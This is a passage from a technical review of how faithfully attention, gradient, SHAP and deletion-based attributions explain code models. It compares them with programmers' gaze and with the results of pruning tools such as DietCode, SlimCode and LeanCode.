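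In CodeBERT, attention weights alone agree with syntax most near the end of the network. Norm-weighted attention, which also accounts for the value vectors, agrees most in layer 2, and layer 4 goes from unremarkable to one of the best. A study that leaves out the value vectors can therefore report that a layer's attention doesn't follow syntax when the information the layer moves follows it closely.

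The special markers show the same problem as the semicolon in the worked example. On average they received more attention than any category of code token, but they contributed less than identifiers or special symbols once Saad and Sharma took vector length into account.

The size of the norms' advantage is uncertain. Saad and Sharma rescaled the norms to lie between 0 and 1, presumably so that the same threshold could apply. Rescaled norms don't have to add up to 1, so a cut-off of 0.3 may select far more or far fewer pairs with norms than with weights. Taking the same number of top pairs from each score would have been fairer.

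Both studies of syntax examined the pre-trained model before it was fine-tuned to detect defects or write summaries, so neither explains a prediction on those tasks. Closeness in the syntax tree is also a poor guide to which tokens matter in many tasks. For example, a call to `strcpy` and the declaration of the buffer it overflows can be in distant branches.

### Summaries and questions about code

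*Thinking Like a Developer?* (Paltenghi and Pradel, 2021) collected 1,508 records of how 91 people read Java methods. Participants read each method's body and then had to choose a name for the method, which is a very short form of summarization. The interface blurred the code except for the tokens around the mouse pointer or cursor, so the researchers could measure how long each token was visible.

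They compared these times with attention in two models, a convolutional network and a small transformer. Each had regular attention and *copy attention*, which selects tokens from the code to repeat in the output. In a talk about the study, Pradel (2023) reported that copy attention had a rank correlation with human attention of 0.49 in the convolutional network and 0.47 in the transformer, compared with 0.08 and −0.20 for regular attention.

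Whether the transformer's attention resembles people's on the same methods therefore depends on which of its weights one looks at, probably because copy attention directly affects the output. For example, one method in the study was named `updateState`, and the word `state` appears throughout its body. That word is useful both to a person naming the method and to a model that can copy words from the body into its output.

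For names that the models predicted fairly accurately, the correlation for copy attention rose to 0.55 in both. Pradel takes this as a reason to build models that imitate people. But some methods are easier to name, and an obvious keyword in the body would improve both the prediction and the agreement.

*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used full-sentence summaries and recorded 27 programmers with an eye tracker as they read 68 Java methods. It also computed SHAP scores, which come from masking parts of the input, for six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 with and without example summaries, StarCoder, Code Llama and an older transformer called NeuralCodeSum.

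They found no general relation between SHAP scores and gaze. For any given model, at most 22% of the methods had a statistically significant correlation, and these correlations were often around 0.5 or −0.5. The models agreed much better with each other, with significant correlations for 85% of the methods. The models depended more than the programmers on comments, return values and literals, and less on method calls.

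Li and colleagues remark that the significant correlations were rarely between −0.5 and 0.5, but their significance threshold produces much of that gap. In a method with 16 tokens, a rank correlation has to be about 0.5 in size to be significant, so weaker ones drop out. The threshold also weakens their second finding, that summaries were no better when a model's focus was closer to the programmers'. That test included only the significant correlations, about 48 of 408 combinations of model and method, judging by the reported p-values.

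In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of processing attention on the same data. They tracked the eyes of 25 developers who answered questions about code, such as whether two threads could wait for each other forever. They then tried to use the attention weights of CodeGen, a decoder with 16 billion parameters, to predict which line a developer would look at next.

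Their own method, follow-up attention, compares neighbouring layers. It links two tokens strongly when mostly the same positions attend to one token in one layer and to the other token in the next. On average, 47% of its top three lines matched the developers' top three. The maximum weight over all heads and layers, made symmetric so that it can also point forward in the file, reached 44.6%, and symmetric first-layer attention reached 42.3%. Attention rollout scored lower. Another developer's reading history also scored 42.3%, so the other three attention measures predicted a developer's next line at least as well as that history did.

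First-layer attention again did better than last-layer attention. Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that later layers contain deeper meaning that developers may not see. The first pair of layers did well even by itself, and the researchers think the token vectors alone might be almost enough. If so, the method mostly finds lines with related words, which is useful for navigation but explains little about how CodeGen arrives at an answer.

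### Writing code from a description

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of attention, gradient and deletion scores, in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*. Two programmers marked the important words in the English descriptions of 1,138 Python tasks, rather than in code. On average, they marked 7 of the 29.6 words in a description. The researchers then applied twelve scoring methods to five open models and checked how well the top-ranked words matched the marked ones.

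The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five models, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement (0 means none, 1 means perfect). Ranges cover the variants within a family.

| Family | Method | F1, top 5 | F1, top 10 | F1, top 20 | Alpha, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.26 |
| Perturbation | SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.18 |
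| Gradient | Four variants | 37.5–38.3% | 46.0–47.9% | 48.0–49.2% | 0.28–0.31 |
| Attention | Six variants | 24.4–33.2% | 39.8–47.2% | 50.3–51.4% | 0.14–0.27 |

The gradient variants are plain gradients and gradient times input. Kou and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients. The top-20 column means little because many descriptions have barely more than 20 words. Choosing five words at random from an average description would give an F1 of about 20%.

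BERT masking replaces one word at a time with the word BERT predicts as most likely in that position, has the code model write the program again, and measures how much the program changes. Kou and colleagues recommend it because it agrees best with programmers. It has the highest F1 agreement, but at the top 10 every gradient variant has a higher alpha, which contradicts the paper's claim that BERT masking leads on both measures there.

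BERT masking's lead may also come partly from BERT itself. If the masked word is "a" or "to", BERT will usually guess it correctly, so the description stays the same and the word gets a score of zero, whatever code model is under test. Words that BERT can't guess tend to be the informative ones, which programmers also mark. This would explain why BERT masking had nearly the same F1 for all five open models, 44 to 47% at the top 5, even though the best of them solved almost seven times as many tasks as the worst.

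Attention varied far more. With last-layer attention, summed while the model read the description, the top-5 F1 was 51.7% for CodeParrot, the highest of any method on that model. For GPT-J it was 7.8%, well below chance. Attention totals in a decoder favour early tokens, and many of the descriptions begin with "Write a function", which nobody would mark as important. That may explain scores below chance, but not the difference between the two models.

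Which model looks most human also depends on the method. Kou and colleagues could apply only the two perturbation methods to GPT-4 because it is a closed model. At the top 5, GPT-4 ranks last of the six models under BERT masking, with an F1 of 30.0%, but narrowly first under SHAP, with 31.7%. They suggest that very large models may have developed their own way of reasoning, but this suggestion is based only on the BERT masking result.

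They also asked 22 students to rate highlighted descriptions for eight tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. For agreement with the students' own focus, SHAP scored 5.13, gradient times input 4.59 and attention 3.62. The order of SHAP and gradient times input was reversed on the other measure of plausibility, overlap with the words programmers marked. For the model used in the student study, a smaller CodeGen, gradient times input had a top-10 F1 of 49.2% on that measure, against 41.1% for SHAP.

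### Repairing bugs

*Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel, 2023) compared the attention of 27 developers with that of two repair models on 16 short Java programs, each with one faulty line. The developers used a blurred editor, and both they and the models were given the line to fix. The average correlation with the developers' attention was 0.44 for Recoder, a transformer that reads the syntax tree, and 0.35 for SequenceR, a recurrent network. Developers correlated with each other at 0.56 on average. The averages again leave out insignificant correlations, which probably raises all three.

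Models with similar correlations can still distribute their attention very differently. SequenceR gave 67.1% of its attention to the faulty line, Recoder 12.7% and the developers 36.8%. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to how they produce a fix: SequenceR has to write out the whole replacement line and copies most of it, whereas Recoder edits the syntax tree. They also suggest that closer agreement with developers may indicate a better repair model. On these programs, however, SequenceR fixed six bugs and Recoder five, and fewer than 3% of either model's patches were correct, compared with 67.3% of the developers'.

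Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, call their scores "attention" but compute them by ablation. In their detailed analysis, they removed one sentence or code fragment at a time from a bug report, had the model Qwen3-32B write a new patch, and measured how much the new patch differed from the original. For 64 of 319 bugs, no single removal made any difference. The model may still have used the report in these cases, because reports often repeat information and the model also had the faulty function.

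Four developers marked the important sections and phrases in 100 of the reports. Repairs succeeded more often when the model's scores were closer to the developers' choices. This could be partly because a clearly written report leads to a better patch and also makes the important passage easier for both the developers and the model to identify. Li and colleagues found no such link for summaries, perhaps because a summary can draw on many parts of a method, while a repair model needs the diagnosis in the bug report.

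### What agreement with people can establish

Programmers' gaze is an inconsistent reference for attribution scores. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, calculated how well one programmer's gaze times match those of others. The correlation was 0.38 and 0.53 in two studies where programmers summarized Java code, and 0.21 when they searched C programs for memory bugs. An attribution that correlates with gaze at 0.2 could therefore be close to the human level in bug finding and far below it in summarization. Li and colleagues give no such reference point, because their human baseline compares the number of fixations with their duration for the same people.

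Su and McMillan then fine-tuned a language model of about 350 million parameters so that its late-layer attention would match gaze times. On programmers it hadn't trained on, the correlation reached 0.45, 0.48 and 0.25 in the same three studies. In two of them, this was higher than the correlation between people. The method works for predicting gaze, which was their goal. But it also means a developer can train attention to resemble human gaze, and the resemblance wouldn't show that the model's output depends on the highlighted words.

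Agreement with people measures plausibility, so researchers shouldn't use it to choose a faithful attribution method. Kou and colleagues use it this way when they recommend BERT masking, and Li and colleagues come close when they suggest looking for methods that align better with human attention. If the models rely heavily on comments, as the SHAP scores indicate, a technique that highlighted method calls instead would agree better with the programmers but describe the models less accurately.

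Ablation scores, such as those of Ehsani and colleagues, are easier to interpret than raw attention because each score measures an effect on the model's output. If these scores don't match what developers focus on, the mismatch is more likely to come from the model than from the scores.

Human focus can still help judge whether an explanation is useful to a developer. A map that highlights commas is little help to someone reviewing a patch, even if the model did depend on them. Su and McMillan want gaze predictions to guide what programming tools display, and Paltenghi and colleagues propose suggesting the next line to read. Neither use requires the attention to be faithful. Other researchers use gaze to train models. *EyeMulator* (2025) teaches code models to imitate it, and *EyeLayer* (2026) builds it into a summarizer.

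A high correlation with gaze doesn't show that a map is useful, though, because a map that highlights what a programmer would have looked at anyway may add nothing. The students' ratings in the study by Kou and colleagues are closer to a test of usefulness, but they measure what people liked, not whether the highlights helped them find a mistake. After seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 students still said they didn't trust the model.

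## Deleting code and measuring the change in output

Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness than comparisons with bug lines or programmers do. *AutoFocus* (Bui, Yu and Jiang, 2019) reported an early result in favour of attention. When a model had to recognise which algorithm a program implements, a statement's attention score correlated with the effect of deleting that statement. According to *Diet Code Is Healthy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the attention came from a gated graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph of the program. The result may not hold for CodeBERT, which is instead a transformer with 144 attention heads.

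### The smallest code that keeps a prediction

A researcher can also remove code for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining code is a candidate for what the model needed. SIVAND, a tool by Rabin and colleagues, does this with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to shrink inputs that make software fail. It splits a function into fragments and runs the model on each. If a fragment still gives the required result, SIVAND splits it further, until no smaller piece works. This is slow because every step requires running the model. Zhang and colleagues found that SIVAND took 104 minutes on 50 Java functions, and estimated that their full dataset of more than a million functions would take over 30,000 hours.

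*WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) argues that code can preserve a prediction without being the reason for it. In its example, a network called seq-GNN reads the body of a Java method that adds an item to a list, and correctly predicts the method's name, `addItem`. The statement `log("Add item;")` and the fragment `mItems.add()` are each enough to produce this prediction alone. Deleting the log statement from the full method hardly changes the probabilities, but deleting `mItems.add()` changes the prediction to `retQueue`.

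They therefore look for a set of code W within the program P that meets three conditions, where M(P) is the model's prediction for P:

- W is sufficient: M(W) = M(P).
- W is necessary: M(P without W) ≠ M(P).
- No shorter W meets both conditions.

This set is called the "wheat", and the rest of the program is the "chaff". The first two conditions are yes-or-no versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

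The necessity condition improves on SIVAND. When Wang and colleagues deleted SIVAND's fragments from the full program, the prediction almost never changed. Still, the models may have used those fragments, and the remaining code may have been enough to produce the same prediction. The log statement shows a general difficulty with deletion tests. Given the log statement alone, the model predicts `addItem`, but it does not when the rest of the method is present and `mItems.add()` is missing. The effect of a piece of code depends on the code around it, so no single score can describe that effect completely.

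Checking every subset of n tokens would take up to 2ⁿ runs, so Wang and colleagues search in two stages. They first test single statements, then pairs, then triples, until they find a combination that is both sufficient and necessary. Then they try to delete each token in that combination or replace it with a word the model has never seen. For CodeBERT, which they tested on writing documentation for Java methods, the search took about 11 seconds per program. The minimal sets averaged 6.8 tokens, and about half consisted only of isolated identifiers.

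They then used these sets to judge attribution methods by checking whether each program's highest-scoring tokens included the *whole* minimal set. For CodeBERT, the table gives the percentage of programs that passed. The last row gives the calculated pass rate for a random ranking, which places all the tokens of a seven-token set in its top fraction q with a probability of about q⁷.

| Method | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% | Top 70% | Top 90% |
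|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 42.0 | 48.4 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| SHAP | 6.2 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 27.3 | 73.6 |
| Random order, seven tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 47.8 |

Attention did far better than integrated gradients and SHAP until the selection covered nearly the whole program. Wang and colleagues hadn't expected this pattern, which was the same for seq-GNN and two other networks. Attention's top 10% of tokens contained the minimal set for 42% of programs. Chance can't explain that, because a random 10% would contain even a one-token minimal set only a tenth of the time. The 6% for the other two methods could be due to chance if enough programs had very small minimal sets.

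At 90%, integrated gradients did worse than chance, so it must often have given a token that the model needed one of the lowest scores. The sign of the scores may be one reason. If tokens were ranked from most positive to most negative, a token with a strong negative score would come last even though it greatly affected the output.

Several problems limit how far this result supports attention. A method fails the test if it misses a single token, so a ranking that finds six of seven tokens counts the same as one that finds none. The minimal sets also seem to include punctuation, as in `mItems.add();`, and punctuation tends to attract attention weight whether or not it passes on information, which would favour attention over integrated gradients. It is also unclear which programs the CodeBERT figures describe. Wang and colleagues write that they used only 79,208 programs for which an exhaustive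 search had found no smaller set, but their breakdown of these programs lists four other models and not CodeBERT.

### Pruning as a test of attention

A transformer's attention computation grows with the square of the input length, so shortening the code saves time and money. Several groups have built tools that delete the tokens a model supposedly needs least. The tools were built for efficiency, but they also serve as deletion tests of explanations on a very large scale. If attention identifies the important tokens, a model should do better on code that has lost its low-attention tokens than on code that has lost random ones.

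Two common tasks for the tools are code search and summarization. In code search, the model finds the function that matches a description. The measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. For summarization, the measure is BLEU-4, which counts the word sequences that a generated summary shares with the original one.

DietCode, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, shortens functions using CodeBERT's attention weights from before any fine-tuning. It averages the attention each token receives over all layers, heads and functions in a large collection, so a token like `return` has the same score wherever it appears. It computes similar averages for 21 types of statement. DietCode keeps the highest-scoring statements that roughly fit the length limit, then deletes low-attention tokens from the lowest-scoring of those statements.

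Zhang and colleagues compared this with deleting random tokens and with keeping only the most frequent ones. For code search they lowered the limit from 200 tokens to 120, and for summaries from 256 to 150. They fine-tuned the models on the shortened code. These are the results for Java:

| Code given to the model | CodeBERT, search | CodeT5, search | CodeBERT, summaries | CodeT5, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
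| Original limit | 0.74 | 0.72 | 18.95 | 20.46 |
| Shortened by attention | 0.71 | 0.71 | 17.29 | 19.25 |
| Shortened at random | 0.68 | 0.68 | 15.63 | 17.65 |
| Shortened by frequency | 0.66 | 0.66 | 16.13 | 18.74 |

Deleting the tokens with the lowest attention scores worked better than deleting tokens at random in every case, by 0.03 in search and about 1.6 points in summaries. For Python the advantage was smaller, at 0.01 for search and 1.0 to 1.5 points for summaries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because Python has fewer auxiliary tokens such as brackets, so attention is more even and the lowest-scoring tokens are closer to a random choice.

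However, DietCode's advantage may owe little to attention scores for individual tokens. When Zhang and colleagues used only the step that selects statements, the MRR for Java search was about 0.68, the same as for random deletion. Deleting only the lowest-attention tokens gave worse results than that as the code got shorter. Neither step alone seems to have done better than random deletion on this task, and the gain came from combining them. Random deletion also scatters gaps across the whole function, while DietCode leaves many statements intact, which could help the model whichever statements they are.

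### Deleting one category at a time

In *Natural Is the Best*, a different group, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), removed each category of token in turn from all training and test functions, fine-tuned the models again, and measured the loss. They also removed fixed shares of random tokens, so the two kinds of removal can be compared at similar rates. The table shows their results for CodeBERT.

| Removed | Share of code, search | MRR | Share of code, summaries | BLEU-4 |
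|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.743 | 0% | 18.58 |
| Symbols | 51% | 0.722 | 52% | 18.47 |
| Random tokens | 50% | 0.611 | 50% | 15.06 |
| Method calls | 37% | 0.682 | 35% | 18.17 |
| Random tokens | 40% | 0.648 | 40% | 16.36 |
| Identifiers | 15% | 0.650 | 16% | 17.87 |
| Method signature | 16% | 0.649 | 11% | 15.86 |
| Random tokens | 10% | 0.706 | 10% | 17.35 |
| Random tokens | 20% | 0.694 | 20% | 17.18 |

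Symbols such as brackets, separators and operators make up half the code, but removing all of them barely reduces performance. The method signature, the line with the method's name and parameters, matters most, although it is a small part of the code. Removing it lowers the BLEU-4 score for summaries by 2.7 points, more than twice the drop from deleting a similar share of the code at random.

This is a problem for DietCode's attention scores. In a heat map of a file-reading function, Zhang and colleagues found that CodeBERT gave considerable attention to symbols such as `}` and `;`, and inferred that the model needs them. The deletions suggest that it doesn't, at least for these two tasks. Wang and colleagues also report that symbols make up about half of the tokens DietCode removes, which is about their share of the code as a whole. DietCode therefore removes symbols at about the same rate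 as random deletion would, so its scores miss the clearest difference between the categories.

Wang and colleagues used their results to build SlimCode, a rule-based tool that does not use attention. It sorts tokens into eight levels of importance and deletes symbols and uncategorised tokens long before anything in the signature. At the highest nominal deletion rate, 50%, SlimCode reached an MRR of 0.719 with CodeBERT, compared with 0.651 for DietCode. The BLEU-4 scores were 18.63 for SlimCode and 17.67 for DietCode.

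The random-deletion scores of 0.611 and 15.06 look much worse than both, but the rates aren't really equal. Random deletion removed half of every function. SlimCode and DietCode only cut functions down to a maximum length, so that a function of n tokens keeps

min(n, (1 − r) · L)

tokens, where r is the nominal deletion rate and L is 200 for search and 256 for summaries. With r = 0.5, the limit for summaries is 128 tokens. The average function in that dataset has only about 100, so many functions lost nothing at all. The comparison between SlimCode and DietCode is fair, since both follow the same rule, but the comparison with random deletion isn't.

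The rates do match in an experiment with GPT-4, where the number of input tokens was nearly the same for all methods. The task was to decide whether a function and a description belonged together. Half of the 400 pairs did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 was right 85% of the time on complete code.

| Deletion rate | Random | DietCode | SlimCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 65% | 78% |
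| 20% | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| 30% | 68% | 62% | 74% |
| 40% | 64% | 57% | 74% |
| 50% | 63% | 56% | 87% |

DietCode did worse than random deletion at every rate, and the same was true for summaries. The direction was consistent even though each figure, based on 400 pairs, has a margin of error of four or five points. SlimCode's figure rose from 74% to 87% when it deleted *more* code, which shows how unstable these figures can be.

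GPT-4 is a closed model, so the attention scores must have come from another model, and this isn't evidence that GPT-4's own attention is unfaithful. Attention scores don't transfer well between models. When Wang and colleagues compared the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens from CodeBERT and CodeT5, the rank correlation was only 0.43. They see this as a reason to base pruning on the code rather than on a model. But a difference between models isn't a flaw in an explanation, since two models may actually rely on different tokens.

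### Which attention to average

A year later, much the same group argued in *LEANCODE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) that DietCode used the wrong weights. DietCode counts the attention a token receives from every other token, but a CodeBERT classifier makes its decision from the vector of one special token at the start. LeanCode therefore uses only the attention that this special token gives in the last layer. For summaries, it uses the decoder's attention to the code and takes the largest weight each token receives during generation.

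LeanCode also accounts for context by computing a separate average for each type of statement, because Wang and colleagues found that the same token can receive much attention in a method signature and little in a condition. Tokens in a signature receive an average score of 1.75 from the readout token, compared with 0.20 in return statements, the next highest, and about 0.04 in `case` statements. The high score for signatures is consistent with the category deletions, in which removing the signature did the most harm. Readout attention from the last layer evidently agrees better with the effects of deletion than total attention over all layers does.

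In this study, the models had trained only on complete code, and each tool removed a fixed share of every test function. The table shows the scores for CodeBERT, which reached 0.726 and 18.25 on complete code.

| Tool | Search, 10% deleted | 30% | 50% | Summaries, 10% deleted | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DietCode | 0.663 | 0.529 | 0.429 | 16.44 | 15.05 | 14.23 |
| SlimCode | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.594 | 17.86 | 16.80 | 15.28 |
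| LeanCode | 0.728 | 0.716 | 0.688 | 18.08 | 17.23 | 16.24 |

LeanCode and SlimCode perform about equally when little code is removed, but LeanCode performs much better when 50% is removed. Wang and colleagues think SlimCode's eight levels are too coarse at 50%, because no symbols are left to remove and the tool has to choose among tokens of the same rank. They compared LeanCode with DietCode and SlimCode but not with random deletion, so the table doesn't show how much of LeanCode's score could be achieved by deleting half the code at random.

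The results support attention as a guide to which tokens are useful in general, but they don't test a heat map for a single function. LeanCode looks up each score in a table of averages from the training data. Wang and colleagues considered using the attention from the function itself but rejected it because, by the time the model has computed those weights, it has done nearly all the computation that pruning should save. The published comparisons therefore don't include the scores a developer would see on screen.

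Pruning results also need care because they measure accuracy, not the change in a model's output. A model could give different answers to many questions and still have the same MRR. Deleting tokens can also bring in new ones, because models cut off long inputs. Removing a hundred brackets makes room for code further down that would otherwise be cut. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason shortened code sometimes scored higher than the original, such as SlimCode's 0.731 against 0.726.

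### Code unlike anything in training

Code models are trained on complete functions, so a function with tokens deleted may be unlike anything in the training data. If the output changes after a deletion, the missing tokens may have mattered, or the change may be due to the unnatural input. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with a model at Facebook that predicts whether a code change will slow a program down. In the paper's example, the likely cause of the slowdown is a call to an unoptimised function. Replacing an unrelated return value with `await 5` could also flip the prediction because no programmer would write that, and an explanation based on the flip would identify the wrong line as the cause.

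*Beyond Fidelity* (2024) found signs of this problem in vulnerability detectors. It compared explanation methods by fidelity, which depends on how the detector responds to changes in the code, and by how many vulnerable lines they covered. The two measures were only weakly correlated. This could mean that the explanations were faithful but the detectors relied on irrelevant code, and training on a more balanced dataset did improve how well some explanations covered the vulnerable lines. But even the retrained detectors reacted to changes unrelated to a vulnerability, which makes the fidelity scores themselves unreliable.

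The code left after a deletion usually doesn't have to parse, because most code models accept any sequence of tokens. Wang and colleagues note in their work on WheaCha that the models they studied don't need code that compiles. Networks that work on a syntax tree do need a tree, so for these WheaCha deletes branches of the tree instead of text. If this cuts off a token that should stay, WheaCha attaches it to the body of the method as a separate statement.

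Deleting whole statements avoids broken syntax, although it can leave a variable in use after its declaration has gone. It also removes more information in one place. Wang and colleagues blame this for DietCode's poor results with GPT-4, which could probably fill in a missing bracket but not a missing statement. The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. In the LeanCode study, the prompts stated that the code was incomplete, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% on complete code to 78% with half the code deleted by DietCode. In the earlier study, without that hint, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 56%. The two experiments used different models and samples, so the hint is only one possible cause of the difference.

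### Replacing code instead of deleting it

Cito and colleagues hide a token and have a language model trained on code suggest plausible replacements. If a replacement flips the prediction, it serves as the explanation. Otherwise they hide another token as well and try again. For the slow code change, they found that the model would no longer predict a problem if the programmer had called `genSimple` instead of `genHandle`. A search took from 30 seconds to ten minutes, depending on the size of the code change.

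One study compared token replacement to SEDC, which deletes tokens until the prediction flips, on a model for detecting unsafe data flows. The better explanation was the one that matched the reasons experts had given, or the shorter one if both matched. Replacement won or tied on 10 of 11 code changes, and deletion on two.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Cito and colleagues began with 30 code changes and dropped those for which they found no explanation of up to five tokens. They apparently filtered using their own method's explanations, since that method explains all 11 remaining changes while SEDC finds no explanation for four of them. Any changes that only SEDC could explain would therefore have been dropped. Checking explanations against the experts' reasons also tests plausibility, not faithfulness. A faithful explanation would fail this test if the model relied on irrelevant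 variable names.

Cito and colleagues say a good counterfactual should change the correct answer as well as the model's. If it changes only the model's answer, they take this as a hint that the prediction was wrong. Three Facebook engineers and researchers who saw explanations for 30 predictions correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases, and their strongest reason for distrusting a prediction was an unreasonable explanation. The study had no control group without explanations, so some of that success may come from the participants' own reading of the code.

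### Retraining on shortened code

If the training data includes incomplete code, a deletion should no longer confuse the model. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, a test of this kind for image classifiers. They removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest in each image, trained a new classifier on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. As Wang and colleagues explain in the WheaCha paper, the drawback is that the result describes the new classifier, not the one that produced the attributions.

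The same is true of the fine-tuned models in the DietCode and SlimCode experiments. CodeBERT still finds the right function after training without symbols, so symbols evidently carry little information that the task requires. But the original CodeBERT may have relied on them. A model trained on code with brackets can use them to find where a statement ends, and may learn to work without them when retrained. The category results are therefore better evidence about the code than about any particular model.

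In WheaCha, Wang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by retraining the model and then checking whether its explanations stay the same. They generated shortened programs, and 458 students and 84 professional developers judged whether each one still suited its original label. Only the programs that failed got a new label. After CodeBERT had also trained on these programs, 96.5% of the minimal sets were identical to the earlier ones, compared with 41.9% of SIVAND's fragments.

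The high figure makes it unlikely that WheaCha's minimal sets are just a reaction to strange input. The figure may be somewhat too favourable to WheaCha, because the additional programs came from its own search procedure and so resembled its fragments more than SIVAND's. The model also learned from the approved programs to connect short fragments with the labels of complete functions, the behaviour WheaCha had reported.

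Khati and colleagues' greedy rationalization also depends on such retraining. They applied it to BART-large, a model that writes tests, using 1,000 samples and repeating the sampling 30 times. They also surveyed practitioners about the results and received 37 usable replies, but a survey can show only whether people find the explanations usable.

Adding code avoids some of these difficulties, since the original program stays complete. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) tests FeatureSHAP, an attribution method based on SHAP, by inserting features that shouldn't contribute to the output and checking whether they get low scores. Some insertions are random noise, which may be as unusual an input for a model as code with parts deleted. Others resemble real features of the input and are harder to identify as irrelevant, but a model might use them, and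 then a high score would be correct.

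## Tests with tokens whose role is known

A heat map may highlight a line unrelated to the flaw for at least three reasons. The model may rely on a spurious token in that line. The line may contain an attention sink, a token that collects weight but passes on little information. Or the highlight may result from how the weights were added up over heads, positions and lines, as when a long line scores high because it has many tokens.

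Replacing the token is the best way to tell reliance from a sink or a summing effect. The replacement should leave the program's behaviour and layout unchanged. For example, `memmove` can replace `memcpy`, since both are C functions that copy a given number of bytes. If the prediction changes noticeably, the model was probably using the original token. If it doesn't, a sink or a summing effect is more likely, although the model may have used another clue instead.

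Researchers can test for a sink by setting the token's value vectors to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed. Deleting the token would shift its weight to other tokens. A summing effect is easier to check, by averaging the scores in each line instead of adding them. If the highlight then disappears, it probably came from the length of the line.

### A highlighted `memcpy`

Pintore and colleagues give an example that more than one of these explanations could fit. A CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flagged a function called `path_name`. The labelled flaw is on line 14, where `strcpy` copies `name` into the memory at `m` without checking that it fits. First-layer attention was higher on lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19 than on line 14, and line 18 calls `memcpy`.

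Pintore and colleagues searched 10,018 vulnerable Devign functions and found `strcpy` in 36 of them, compared with 766 occurrences of `memcpy`. They suggest that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability, but they didn't replace or remove the call to see whether the prediction changed.

The counts support it only weakly. At most 7.6% of the vulnerable functions contain `memcpy`, and if it is equally common in safe functions, it doesn't help the detector distinguish the two. Pintore and colleagues don't report how many safe functions contain it. The detector also did barely better on this test than a program that flags every function, so its correct prediction may not reflect anything specific to `path_name`.

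Line length could explain part of the pattern. Line 1 is the function's signature, which copies no memory but has 15 names and symbols, compared with seven in the `strcpy` statement. The `strcpy` line still scored 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the harmless lines averaged at most 0.41.

Swapping `memcpy` for `memmove` in `path_name` would test the explanation directly. A second test would give safe functions a `memcpy` call that never runs and count how many the detector then flags. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) describes a similar addition, `if (5!=5) return;`, which can't make a function vulnerable. Rahman and colleagues ran tests that changed function names as well as variable names.

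### Two cases with integrated gradients

The same question can arise with gradient scores. A thesis, *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Detection*, applied integrated gradients to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model. The prompt included a few labelled examples similar to the function under test. Of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, 40 to 52% came from these examples. Even when the prediction was correct, fewer than 2% of the 50, or less than one token on average, were vulnerable tokens.

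These shares are hard to interpret without knowing what the prompt contained. Suppose it had three examples, each as long as the tested function. The examples would then make up about three quarters of the code, so random scores would select them more often than integrated gradients did. If 7% of the tested function were vulnerable, as in the median Big-Vul function, vulnerable tokens would make up 1.75% of the code, so the result of "fewer than 2%" could be close to chance.

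The examples are meant to influence the answer, so they aren't spurious. Choosing similar examples improved detection in Python and JavaScript, but not reliably in C and C++. This intervention is evidence that the model uses the examples, but it doesn't show which of their tokens matter.

Al Debeyan and colleagues also used integrated gradients to guide their cleaning of LineVul's data. Besides comments, the scores highlighted memory operations and input checks that weren't themselves flawed. The researchers added repaired functions so that similar operations would also appear in harmless examples. After they had also removed the comments, F1 rose to 0.96, and the increase was statistically significant across ten runs (p = 0.0019).

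However, deleting comments also lets more code fit within LineVul's 512-token limit. When Al Debeyan and colleagues replaced CodeBERT with LongCoder, a model for longer inputs, and raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.94 on the original data but stayed at 0.96 on the cleaned data. Some of the improvement from cleaning may therefore have come from fitting more code into the input, not from removing a bias.

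Integrated gradients helped find something to fix here, but the improvement doesn't prove that LineVul had relied on comments. To test that, the researchers could have kept the original detector, replaced each comment in the test functions with neutral text of the same length, and counted how many predictions changed.

### Separators, newlines and first tokens

Measurements in code models make it plausible that attention sinks explain many highlights. In CodeBERT, Saad and Sharma found that the marker at the start of the input received the most attention in layers 2 to 4, while attention to the separator marker peaked between layers 5 and 7. The pattern was similar for Java and Python. Saad and Sharma think a head puts weight on these markers when nothing in the input is relevant to it, because its weights must add up to 1.

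Sharma and Fard (2022) trained a BERT model from scratch on Java code without comments and reached a different conclusion in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*. The two markers received an average weight of at most 0.10, compared with up to 0.6 in a BERT model trained on English. Identifiers received 30 to 45% of the attention in the first 11 layers, and separators such as `;` and `{` received the most in the last layer.

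The studies may disagree partly because they counted attention differently. The 30 to 45% must be a total for all identifiers, since a function's many identifiers can't each receive that much. Sharma and Fard acknowledge that identifiers and separators may score high because they are the most common tokens. In a function of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.10 on one marker would be ten times an even share. The models were also trained differently, so some of the difference in attention may be real.

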